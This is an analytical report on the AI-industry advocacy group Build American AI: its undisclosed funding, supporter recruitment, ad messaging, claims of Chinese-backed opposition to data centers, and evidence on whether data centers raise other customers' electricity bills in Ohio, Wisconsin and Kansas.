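Critics call this kind of funding dark money, political spending whose original donors are not publicly disclosed. They object mainly because people judge a message partly by who is paying for it. An ad saying that data centers do not raise household bills deserves closer scrutiny if the money came from a company that wants to build one nearby. A donor can also tell a governor about a gift in private, so the governor may know whom to thank even though voters do not know who gave.

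Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms. It criticizes both OpenAI's circle and its competitor Anthropic. The center argues that so much money drowns out ordinary people. It wants stronger disclosure rules and, eventually, an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending. Disclosure alone would not address the objection to the amount of money, since the $50 million that Andreessen Horowitz gave openly can buy as many ads as $50 million given in secret.

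Defenders of donor privacy often cite NAACP v. Alabama, a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that the civil rights organization did not have to give the state its membership lists, because members had faced threats and lost jobs when their names became known. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. Defenders worry that people will not support an unpopular cause if their neighbors, employers or government can find out. Data centers were unpopular in much of the country by 2026, and a landowner or electrician who wanted one built might reasonably prefer to give anonymously. However, the court has generally accepted disclosure rules for election spending, and issue ads that run shortly before an election are close to the line between issue advocacy and election spending.

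Brockman's donation was public, employees objected, and he stopped giving. Defenders of privacy could cite this as evidence that disclosure discourages people from taking part in politics, while critics of dark money could say that disclosure worked, because people affected by a powerful man's political spending found out about it and could respond. The critics have the stronger argument here. Brockman faced criticism from colleagues, which is far milder than what NAACP members faced in Alabama, and a rule that named only very large donors would not identify the landowner or the electrician.

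Such a rule would also affect Leading the Future's opponents. Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety rules and is tied to three super PACs, has the same legal form as Build American AI. Its dispute with Leading the Future is over AI regulation rather than data centers. It had more than $50 million in cash in April 2026, according to one of its leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million, so at least $30 million had come from donors the public could not identify.

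Public First Action also gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that backs Democrats, in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the rival network's money is easy to trace, including $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to its Public First super PAC. Anthropic also disclosed its gifts to Public First Action, a nonprofit, and, as Sledge reports, barred it from spending them on elections. Anthropic's role is therefore clearer than that of Build American AI's unnamed donors. But a restricted gift can pay for a group's other work and free the rest of its money for elections, and the public does not know whose money went to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

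## How the group recruits supporters and what its ads say

Build American AI spent most of its first ten months campaigning on whether Congress or the states should regulate AI, rather than on data centers. It built its list of supporters during that campaign, and its ads in the summer of 2026 still relied heavily on the same arguments.

### The campaign for one national AI policy

When the group launched in October 2025, its organizers told Axios that it would promote federal AI rules and oppose separate state rules. On 24 November the network began a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws on the same subject. It planned television, digital and social media ads, and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week, according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*. That would average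 about 19 calls per member of Congress.

OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had already lobbied for a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules. The House included it in its version of President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the ban failed in the Senate. People familiar with the discussions told CNBC that by November the White House and congressional Republicans planned to try again by adding language to a must-pass spending bill. In December Trump signed an executive order calling for a federal framework that would preempt state laws, and Moore found that Build American AI applauded it. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so the group still needed Congress to act.

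Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the network spent millions to defeat, said on CNBC that he also wanted a federal standard, but he objected to stopping the states before Congress had solved the problem. His objection was hard to answer because, according to Transformer, the network had never detailed what the national standard should contain. People could therefore agree with the slogan whether they wanted strict national rules or hardly any.

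### What half a million sign-ups cost

On 24 February 2026, the group said more than 500,000 people nationwide had signed up as supporters. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), it had recruited them through online petitions and digital outreach and wanted a million "activists" by Memorial Day, in late May. The group said its supporters were calling congressional offices, writing to Congress and signing petitions, but not donating money.

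Transformer estimated that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on the ads that collected people's contact details. These ads had received 10 to 12 million views by the beginning of March, and Transformer concluded that they appeared to be the main source of the list. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered its questions about the ads.

Based on 500,000 sign-ups, each cost $1.00 to $1.20. Leading the Future's leaders told the news outlet Punchbowl that the list had grown to nearly a million. If the same ads had produced all those names, each would have cost about 50 to 60 cents.

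The real cost may have been higher, since the estimate leaves out staff, design and advertising on other platforms. It also assumes that every name came from the ads, which would mean one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views. Online ads typically get a click from about one view in a hundred, so some of the names may have come from elsewhere. Even so, $600,000 would be only 6% of the $10 million campaign.

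A sign-up shows that a person saw an appeal, liked it enough to respond and gave the group contact details, but not that they support data centers. In its ads, the group asked people to help the US AI industry "beat China" and to "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home", and someone can want both and still oppose a data center near their home.

Responding to an ad may not show support for the group's position on regulation. One ad said that "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to support Trump's call for a national standard. Someone who wanted tough rules for AI companies could have responded to either. But the group's website offered a letter for people to send to legislators, which proposed to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

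Brad Carson of the rival group Public First Action called Build American AI's list of supporters "vaporware", a term for a product that a company advertises but never delivers. Transformer wrote that the list contained plenty of real people, but that nobody could say how many were strongly committed to Build American AI's mission. Transformer also criticized Carson's group for claiming to fight "Big Tech" while using Anthropic's money.

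If the 500,000 people on the list were spread evenly across the US population, only about 30,000 would live in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin combined. About 4,400 would live in Kansas, or 35 for each of its 125 state House districts. A Kansas legislator would certainly notice 35 calls about a data center bill, but most people on a list like this ignore any given request, so the group would probably need to recruit many more people there to produce that many calls.

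### The cryptocurrency model

Transformer identified Stand With Crypto as a likely model for the list. Coinbase, the most popular US cryptocurrency exchange, created Stand With Crypto as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and was also one of the largest donors to the super PAC Fairshake. The two groups had no formal connection but often worked toward the same goals. Fairshake spent money on elections, while Stand With Crypto mobilized voters. Chris Lehane, who later helped found Leading the Future, often gets credit for the strategy.

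Stand With Crypto gave candidates letter grades for their positions on cryptocurrency. Members of its local chapters called and wrote to their representatives, and the group visited the Capitol at least four times to argue for policies that Fairshake's donors also wanted. Few of its supporters became effective organizers. But its list of supporters allowed the industry to talk about the "crypto voter" instead of a few rich executives, and politicians who dismissed the cause risked seeming to dismiss their constituents. Reporters who doubted that many such voters existed had to mention the large number of supporters that Stand With Crypto reported.

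The industry said it had mobilized 52 million people in 2023. That is about one in five American adults, so the figure is very unlikely to count only people who took political action.

An AI group has even more to gain from such a list of supporters, because many voters in both parties resent the political influence of technology billionaires. But it's harder to build a committed following for data centers than for cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency owners could gain or lose money from the rules, and Coinbase could recruit from its millions of customers. People who use a chatbot have little reason to care where its servers are. The people with the most at stake in a data center often live near it, and many of them were already going to hearings to oppose it.

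### What the ads and posts say

Ecarma's 9 September article quotes many of the group's ads and social media posts. The table sorts them by type of appeal, along with the sign-up ads Transformer described and the standards from the August announcement.

| Appeal | Build American AI's message | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Data centers create "dignified jobs" | Social media posts |
| Competition with China | "Beat China"; "America must lead the AI race" | Sign-up ads; Meta ads |
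| Household bills | Protect residential ratepayers; make developers pay their share | Announcement |
| Local choice | Let each community decide | Announcement |
| Opportunity for Black communities | AI can create "a more inclusive economy" | Meta ads and a web page |
| One national policy | "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt" | Ad in August 2026 |

The paid ads in the table promote AI or national AI policy, while the group defends data centers most directly in its social media posts. In one post, it said that data centers "are not evil" and that they provide jobs and services. In the quoted ad closest to the subject, the group asks people to sign a letter to Congress calling for a national AI plan that would include "investment in grid capacity and chipmaking". A voter could agree with that letter without knowing that the group wanted to change opinion about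 data centers.

Ecarma reports that the group concentrated its latest ads on Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, but none of the quoted wording mentions a project or utility in those states. Readers can check the targeting of individual ads in Meta's library of political ads, which shows when each ad ran and how its audience was divided among the states.

Build American AI wrote of the men and women who build infrastructure, "Their jobs are not temporary." Ecarma disputes this because most of the direct jobs at a data center are in its construction. Both can be right if builders move from one finished site to the next. That would give construction workers lasting employment, but a town that approves a single project may see them leave when it is complete.

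The messages about China are simpler. They present AI as a national contest that the US must win, and some of the ads add flags. The implication is that people should accept local drawbacks for a national benefit. This may appeal to someone who worries about China, but it doesn't explain why the data center has to be in their town.

On bills, the August announcement promised that construction "must benefit communities first". Axios concluded that supporters of data centers were counting on voters to view construction more favorably if the industry paid its own costs, generated local tax revenue and gave communities a choice. But none of the ads Ecarma quoted promises anything about bills or local control, the two subjects on which the Republican senatorial committee had most wanted the industry to reassure voters. Ecarma wrote nine days after the announcement, and the group's later ads may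 have said more about both.

The "inclusive economy" ads show young Black professionals. Their web page uses stock photographs, including one that its seller lists under the keywords "Corporate, black man and smile". The people pictured therefore aren't necessarily supporters or beneficiaries, but many advertisers use stock photographs, so the choice proves little about the group's sincerity. More importantly, the ads are about using AI and don't address Black residents' objections to data centers near their homes. Branches of the NAACP have joined campaigns against projects in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Prichard, Alabama.

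Other ads attack Wall Street elitism, an unusual theme for a group whose network gets most of its disclosed money from a venture capital firm and a technology executive. Together with the flags and the "inclusive economy" language, these ads suggest that the group is trying to reach conservatives and liberals separately. This is easy to do online, where a group can show each audience a different message.

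People in the three states could easily mistake other organizations' ads for Build American AI's. Gaul (2026) reported in *Residents weigh benefits and concerns as Project Lighthouse data center ads hit* that the developers of the $15 billion data center in Port Washington ran their own ads across southeastern Wisconsin in October. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, has also set up advocacy groups in eight states under names such as Virginia Connects. Moore found that these groups' ads in five states, none of them Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin, had nearly 54 million views on YouTube. The claim that data centers "are paying their own energy costs" comes from those ads, not Build American AI's.

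### China and the $23.6 billion

In its posts, Build American AI has blamed "foreign adversaries", particularly China, for what it calls "data center panic". It wrote that "China-aligned networks helped fuel the campaigns" that stalled $23.6 billion of AI infrastructure across 14 states.

The $23.6 billion figure is the combined value of five projects. It comes from *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI* by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency policy nonprofit, which collects the findings of a two-part investigation by Sam Lyman, the institute's head of research. In the second part, published on 29 June 2026, Lyman described 21 local campaigns involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small far-left party.

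| Project | Value | What happened | The party's role, according to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | The village called it "not feasible" and the developer withdrew | Supported a residents' group |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | The county paused permits and later adopted a two-year moratorium | Led the campaign |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | The city refused annexation and the project moved to county land | Worked with two other groups |
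| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | The city refused to rezone the site | Brought residents to city hall |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew | Amplified a campaign led by residents |

The five projects are in four states. The party campaigned in 14 states, including two where it lost. These numbers are easy to confuse because the institute's page describes 21 campaigns in 14 states that held up about $23.6 billion. The institute calls this total conservative because at least five other stalled projects had no published value. Even with those projects, it says the party's successes were concentrated in nine states.

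The connection to China is Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and sold a software company in 2017. Between 2017 and 2023, organizations he controlled sent about $278 million to six US nonprofits. In 2023 the New York Times found that groups in his network shared staff and offices and published material closely aligned with the Chinese government's positions. The party and Singham's nonprofits share many leaders. The institute called the party his "primary political vehicle", according to Garry's List's *Why California is a crucial artery in Beijing's campaign against American AI*.

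However, the party isn't one of the six nonprofits. The most detailed criticism of the investigation is *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, a blog post by Masley, who disagrees with people who want to block data centers. Masley accepts that Singham's network is aligned with the Chinese Communist Party but points out that Lyman does not show that Singham funds the Party for Socialism and Liberation. The party's founders broke away from another socialist party in 2004, long before Singham began funding the network, so it might have opposed data centers without him. There is good evidence that the party's leaders have ties to a network friendly to Beijing, but no public evidence that Beijing directed the five campaigns.

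It's also doubtful that the party stopped most of the projects. Masley concedes that the party clearly mattered in Prince George's County, where it trained residents to canvass, collected 20,000 signatures and turned out large crowds before the county paused permits. In DeForest, which accounts for more than half of the $23.6 billion, a local residents' group led the opposition, and Wisconsin Watch exposed the secrecy agreements around the deal. The Tucson project was going ahead on its new site.

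Even if the party were responsible for the outcome in all five places, its effect would have been small. The projects there, which ran into trouble between August 2025 and January 2026, would together equal about 8% of the value that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed from the start of 2025 to March 2026. The Prince George's County project would equal less than 2%.

According to Masley, the second report describes the opposition to data centers as "real and mostly homegrown". Lyman does not claim that China created it. In the first part of the investigation, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) called worries about water, electricity costs and the grid legitimate. Build American AI left out these qualifications.

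The story changed further as others repeated it. The Wisconsin radio station WSAU told listeners the party had helped delay, block or shrink four projects in the state. The institute lists four campaigns in Wisconsin, but one was a general statewide effort and another sought moratoriums in Madison and Dane County. WSAU also linked the party to Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. OpenAI, which discovered the accounts, had attributed them to a private Chinese firm that probably worked for provincial governments.

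Defenders of the claim can point to some real Chinese activity. Besides the accounts that OpenAI banned, X identified about 200 suspected Chinese accounts trying to turn Americans against data centers, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), the head of a group that opposes data center regulation described asking Congress to investigate. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* drew on the first part of Lyman's investigation to argue that foreign actors, especially those tied to the Chinese Communist Party, were working to slow AI infrastructure construction in the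 US.

But researchers found little sign that foreign activity had changed opinion. The 200 accounts were a thousandth of the suspected Chinese accounts X had identified. Elon Musk, who owns X, also has an AI business that needs data centers. OpenAI, which needs them too, said the accounts it banned had attracted little attention and had joined an existing debate. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much," according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reported that Graphika, a social media analysis company, had tracked the opposition for a year and found that Americans were leading it. Linvill and Graphika commented before the second part of Lyman's investigation appeared, so they weren't assessing its evidence about local organizing.

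Accusing the wrong people can also lead to lawsuits. Kevin O'Leary, an investor planning a huge data center in Utah, said two local organizations were working for the Chinese government. He later admitted he had no evidence that China funded them, and Fox News broadcast a correction. Most of the people he had named sued him for defamation.

Build American AI's claim has a small basis in fact, but its wording suggests much more foreign influence than the evidence supports. The institute's best argument is that local debate works only when the public can see "who is bankrolling and influencing the campaigns", and by that standard Build American AI should name its own donors.

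### National rules for AI and local choice for data centers

The group wants Congress to override state AI laws, yet one of its four standards for data centers is to let each community decide. The easiest way to reconcile these positions is to consider whom each decision affects. A developer usually offers the same AI model in every state, so a New York rule about testing it can affect the product people use in Kansas. A zoning decision in DeForest applies only there, where residents would hear a data center's noise and see its power lines.

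The executive order that the group applauded made a similar distinction. It directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt many state AI laws but not state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A person could consistently support both the order and local control of data centers.

The group also says that the country must build data centers to stay ahead of China, which makes this distinction harder to maintain. If that is true, a town that refuses a data center affects people far beyond its borders, just as New York does when it regulates a model. AI products can also do harm locally, such as when an employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, and states have long protected their residents from unfair business practices.

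Both positions suit the industry. Preemption would remove state rules that AI companies dislike, and local choice is a good argument against statewide moratoriums. Developers need only enough suitable sites, and some towns will probably agree if the state leaves the decision to them.

The positions are compatible, then, as long as the group accepts a local refusal as readily as a local approval. But it can use its claims about China to dismiss a community's no vote as the result of foreign propaganda. If a state legislature considered a bill in 2027 to stop counties from adopting moratoriums, the group's response would be a better test. The bill would make data centers easier to build, but the group would have to oppose it to meet its own standard.

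## Whether data centers raise other customers' electricity bills

In its standards, Build American AI calls on developers to pay their share and on states to protect residential ratepayers. The Data Center Coalition claims in its ads that data centers already pay their own energy costs. Most studies of the years before the current boom found little sign that other customers were subsidizing data centers. But since then, expected demand from data centers has added billions of dollars to the cost of power in the regional market that includes Ohio.

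### How one large customer changes other people's bills

Electricity bills cover the cost of power plants, the high-voltage transmission lines that carry power across a region, and local equipment such as substations. The cost of local equipment is the easiest to assign, because a substation often serves a single data center and the utility can charge that customer for it. A transmission line usually serves many customers, so regulators spread its cost across a utility's territory or even several states.

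In Kansas and Wisconsin, utilities charge customers for the cost of the power plants they own, plus a profit that regulators allow. In Ohio, other companies own the plants and sell the electricity in a regional market, so customers pay the market price.

A new customer can lower everyone's bills because many of a utility's costs are fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Plants and lines then cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about what a site drawing 230 megawatts around the clock would use. If the utility has enough spare capacity to serve it without spending more on plants and lines, that cost falls to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

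If the utility instead has to spend another $300 million a year and charges everyone the same price, the price rises to 10.8 cents. The older customers together then pay $83 million more a year for the same amount of electricity. Their bills fall only if the extra spending is below $200 million a year, because the data center then pays more than it costs to serve, and rise if the spending is above that.

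A data center can also raise other customers' bills even if it pays for everything a utility builds to serve it. If demand grows faster than new power plants can open, buyers compete for limited supply and the price rises for all of them.

### What happened to bills before the boom

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), written for the consulting firm E3, reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition paid for the review and read it before publication. One of the studies, which E3 did for a research commission of Virginia's legislature, found that data centers had not shifted costs to households or small businesses in the world's largest data center market. Another E3 study, of Amazon sites in four utility territories, found that each site paid on average $3.4 million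 more than it cost to serve.

Researchers outside E3 reached similar results. Watten, Bistline and Blanford estimate that data centers modestly reduced average US rates from 2015 to 2024 by spreading fixed costs over more sales. *Winning the AI Race* (2026), by Guo and Seshadri, University of Wisconsin–Madison economists who oppose a statewide moratorium, cites this estimate and notes that most of Wisconsin's recent rate increases came before its data centers. Transmission charges there rose 43% between 2019 and mid-2025, and customers still owed about $1 billion for power plants that had closed or soon would.

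Beer and colleagues also cite a finding that electricity rates rose least in states where demand grew most, such as Texas and Virginia, and most in states where demand fell, such as California and New York. This comparison is weaker evidence because rates depend on many other things, including fuel prices and the cost of preventing wildfires, and because developers may prefer states where power is already cheap.

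Some studies in the review do not favor the industry. A Georgia Tech working paper found that rates rose slightly on average in a group of US counties after their first data center arrived. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found no general link between growing demand and rising rates, except in PJM's territory. PJM is the grid operator for Ohio and all or part of 12 other states.

Beer and colleagues acknowledge that there are few quantitative studies, that most cover only past years and that many show only correlation. Utilities also had more spare capacity in the years studied than many do now. The results are good evidence against blaming data centers for a decade of rising bills, but they can't show who will pay for the much larger sites under construction.

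### Large-load tariffs in the three states

Regulators have used large-load tariffs to try to keep data centers from raising other customers' bills. These tariffs are mainly meant to protect other customers if a developer reserves a lot of power and then uses much less, or leaves early. Beer and colleagues counted 38 of them between 2018 and 2026. Utilities introduced 30 of those in 2025 and 2026, so most have had little time to work.

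| | AEP Ohio | We Energies, Wisconsin | Evergy, Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's decision | July 2025 | April 2026 | November 2025 |
| Applies to | New data centers above 25 MW | Customers of 100 MW or more | New loads of 75 MW or more |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85% of reserved capacity | Full cost of power plants built for the customer | 80% of reserved capacity |
| Contract | Up to 4 years of growth, then at least 8 years | At least 15 years | Up to 5 years of growth, then 12 years |
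| Leaving early | Three years of minimum charges | Exit penalty | Minimum bills for the rest of the contract |
| Collateral | Required unless the company has strong credit and ample cash | Financial guarantees | Two years of minimum bills, less discounts for good credit |

On 9 July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted a settlement between AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate, the commission's staff and others that set the utility's data center tariff (PUCO, 2025). The previous minimum was 65% of reserved capacity, according to the law firm Vorys. The utility calculates the new minimum from either the customer's contracted capacity or its highest monthly demand in the past 11 months, Utility Dive reported. Smaller data centers get easier terms. Customers can pay the exit fee to leave only after eight years, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*.

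The minimum payment under the Ohio rule covers the infrastructure that brings electricity to a data center, as AEP described it. News reports often describe the rule more broadly, as a duty to pay for 85% of the energy a data center expects to need. AEP Ohio delivers power but does not build power plants for its customers, so the tariff can't make a data center pay for one.

We Energies' tariff does cover the cost of power plants. The utility had proposed an option letting data centers pay only 75% of that cost, but the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin removed it, according to the commission's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026). The commission also lowered the tariff's threshold from 500 megawatts to 100, so it applies to smaller sites too.

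The Wisconsin rule applies only to We Energies, however. Two weeks later the commission approved a contract between another utility, Alliant, and a data center in Beaver Dam with a minimum commitment of only 10 years, Guo and Seshadri found. A future commission could also change the We Energies terms.

The Kansas Corporation Commission says the rates in Kansas should cover what it costs Evergy to serve each additional large customer. Evergy's tariff, *Large Load Power Service* (2025), requires a customer that leaves to give three years' notice and pay an exit fee equal to the minimum bills left in its contract or 12 months of minimum bills, whichever is more. A customer that gives less notice also owes double the minimum bill for each month of notice missed. After five years, a customer may give up no more than 25 megawatts of capacity free of charge.

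Tariffs can also discourage developers from reserving power they may never need. Before Ohio's tariff took effect, developers had expressed interest in more than 30 gigawatts from AEP Ohio. They paid for studies of only 13 gigawatts and signed binding contracts for 5.6, according to AEP Ohio figures cited by Guo and Seshadri.

### An example with 500 megawatts

Suppose a data center reserves 500 megawatts and its utility builds the lines and substations to deliver them. This equipment costs $60 million a year, which the utility would recover by charging an illustrative price of $10 a month for each kilowatt reserved. But the data center uses only 200 megawatts. The table shows how much of the cost it would cover under different minimums.

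| Minimum payment | Megawatts billed | Data center pays per year | Cost left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $24 million | $36 million |
| 65%, AEP Ohio's earlier rule | 325 | $39 million | $21 million |
| 80%, as in Kansas | 400 | $48 million | $12 million |
| 85%, AEP Ohio's current rule | 425 | $51 million | $9 million |

If the utility divided the leftover cost equally among a million other customers, each would pay $36 a year without a minimum and $9 with the 85% rule. They would pay less if the utility found another use for the idle equipment. The regulator could also refuse to let the utility pass on the cost, and the utility's shareholders would then lose the money.

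The new tariff therefore removes three-quarters of the burden compared with having no minimum. But AEP Ohio already had a 65% minimum, so the new tariff only cuts the burden from $21 million to $9 million. If the data center used all 500 megawatts, it would pay the full $60 million and the minimum would have no effect.

Evergy's actual prices are higher because they also cover power plants. Its demand charge, the part of the bill based on a customer's peak use, is $22.985 a month per kilowatt in summer and $20.817 in winter. A customer that reserved 500 megawatts and used 200 would owe about $103 million a year in demand charges, twice what it would owe on its actual use.

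At the same prices, that customer's exit fee would be more than $1 billion if it left with ten years remaining. Before any discount for good credit, Evergy would hold about $207 million in collateral, roughly a fifth of the fee. If the customer were bankrupt and had no solvent parent company to pay the rest, other customers could still face a large loss.

### Transmission lines

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that minimum payments do not change the basic division of costs. Its analyst Mike Jacobs told Moore that in most cases before regulators, data centers were not paying to build new power plants, and that some utility agreements passed transmission costs on to all customers.

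The group's most detailed evidence concerns the lines that connect data centers to the grid. *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills. We Have the Receipts* (Jacobs, 2025) examined utilities' plans in seven PJM states, including Ohio, and found 130 cases in which utilities were connecting data centers under rules that spread the cost over all customers. The connections planned in 2024 cost $4.3 billion in total, often $25 million to $100 million each.

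These costs reach households through a gap between state and federal regulation. A utility adds the connection to its local transmission plan, which becomes part of PJM's regional plan without a regulator reviewing it. The utility then combines the cost with its other transmission spending and files the total with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). When the total reaches state regulators, they can no longer tell that a particular line serves one customer.

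The $4.3 billion, though, is the cost of building the equipment, not the amount of the subsidy, and customers repay it over many years. Guo and Seshadri assume that Wisconsin customers pay about 13% of an investment's cost each year. At that rate, the seven-state total would be about $560 million a year, and data centers cover part of that through their own transmission charges. Jacobs has identified a flaw in the rules, but the net cost to other customers is well below $4.3 billion.

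Jacobs wrote before the Kansas and Wisconsin decisions narrowed the gap. Evergy must charge a large customer for upgrades that serve only that customer, according to T&D World's *Kansas Approves New Power Rate Plan to Support Large Energy Users*. The Southwest Power Pool, the regional grid operator, still handles wider transmission projects under FERC's supervision.

In Wisconsin, the commission ordered We Energies to address the risk that transmission costs would shift to existing customers. Guo and Seshadri report that those customers may still have to pay $63 million in 2027 and nearly $100 million in 2028 for lines related to data centers. Wisconsin belongs to a regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), that spreads the cost of major lines across 15 states, so customers in a state that refused every data center could still help pay for a line that serves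 one in another state.

### The PJM capacity auction

The largest cost that the Ohio tariff does not cover comes from PJM's capacity auctions. In these auctions, PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, separately from paying for the electricity they produce. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. It then pays every accepted plant the price of the highest offer it accepted.

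New demand can raise costs for people who use no more electricity, because the price of the last plant needed applies to all capacity. For example, if a region needs 100,000 megawatts and the last plant's price is $50 per megawatt per day, customers pay $5 million a day. If data centers then add 5,000 megawatts and the next plant's price is $100, the total rises to $10.5 million. The data centers pay $500,000 of that, and everyone else pays $10 million, twice as much as before. A minimum payment in the data centers' tariff would not prevent this increase, because they already pay the market price for all the capacity they use.

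Actual prices rose much more than in this example. The price per megawatt-day rose from $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It reached $329.17 and then $333.44 in the next two auctions, where a temporary cap kept it from going higher. PJM (2026) reported in July that the price in the latest auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, was again at the cap, now $325. The capacity cost $16.4 billion in total, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target.

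Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring of Monitoring Analytics, attributed $6.3 billion of that total, or 38%, to data centers. He estimated that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total over the last four auctions.

The $6.3 billion works out to about $94 a year for each of the 67 million people in PJM's region, but businesses pay much of it and data centers pay some. PJM notes that some customers have their own power plants or long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

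Goodnight (2026) estimated in *Data Centers, Ohio's Electric Grid, and Your Power Bill*, a report for the advocacy group Innovation Ohio, that data centers would cost the average Ohio family $70 more a month by 2028. Even if households paid the monitor's entire $6.3 billion, a family of three would pay about $24 a month, so most of the $70 would have to come from other costs, such as transmission or the electricity itself.

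Data centers account for only part of the price rise. Beer and colleagues compared the auctions for 2024 and 2025 and attributed about half of the increase to growing demand, mainly from data centers, and the rest to changes to the auction rules, power plant closures and other causes. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on data centers and energy, put most of the blame on PJM. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

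PJM's mistakes may well have made the increase worse, but that doesn't rule out data centers as a cause, because a flawed auction and a surge in demand can both raise the price. Even the review that the industry paid for attributes about half of a ninefold price increase to demand that came mainly from data centers.

High prices should encourage companies to build more plants, which would eventually bring prices down. In the latest auction, however, new plants and improvements to old ones added only 525 megawatts of capacity, about enough for one large data center.

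### Paying for data centers that may never open

PJM buys capacity for expected demand, so customers can pay for data centers that don't exist yet. The monitor linked $6.5 billion of the previous auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive.

PJM had planned a "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to fill its shortfall. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC approved only part of the plan in September 2026 because of concerns about who would pay. By November, utilities had since lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

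The monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its next regular auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026). PJM refused. On 27 November, advocates from Ohio and four other states asked FERC to postpone the auction, due on 9 December, and order a separate one for data centers. PJM replied that a late change would disrupt the market, that the price cap already protected customers, and that buying less capacity could weaken reliability, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

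PJM's point about reliability is serious, because data centers that did open would draw on the same supply as everyone else. But a few large customers can change PJM's forecast by thousands of megawatts within months, so it is hard to accept its other argument, that uncertainty about data centers was no different from other uncertainty in its forecasts.

Wisconsin and Kansas are much less exposed to this kind of price rise. MISO, which includes Wisconsin, runs a capacity auction, but the state's utilities own most of the plants they need, so a high auction price has less effect on their customers. The Southwest Power Pool, which includes Kansas, has no capacity auction. The bigger danger in both states is that a utility will build plants for customers who never arrive, and their tariffs address that risk.

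Guo and Seshadri estimated how much household bills in Wisconsin could rise if those protections failed. They assumed that 40% of a $37.5 billion investment plan by We Energies' parent company would serve data centers. If a quarter of the resulting cost fell on other customers, a typical household would pay $8 to $10 more a month. If only 25% of the plan served data centers, the increase would be $5 to $6. These figures are estimates of what the tariff could prevent, not forecasts.

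### The White House pledge

In the ratepayer protection pledge of March 2026, seven technology companies promised to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their data centers need. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and pay "whether they use the electricity or not."

The last promise resembles the minimum payments in a large-load tariff, and a company that kept all the promises would address most of the Union of Concerned Scientists' objections. But the companies agreed to negotiate the rates "voluntarily", and the proclamation has no penalties, deadlines or procedure for checking compliance. It also covers only the seven companies, while other developers build many of the data centers those companies use.

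The pledge faces a further problem in Ohio. Bowring said companies could not meet it under PJM's current rules, because their demand raises the auction price for everyone else. A company could largely avoid this by opening enough new power plants at the same time as its data center, but plants usually take longer to build. Bowring wants data centers either to contract for their own generation or to buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* that other energy market experts also doubted the pledge would protect households.

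Some of the companies have resisted binding versions of their promises. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the AEP Ohio settlement in the year before they signed the pledge. They proposed an alternative that would have put more costs on residential bills, according to *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents residential customers.

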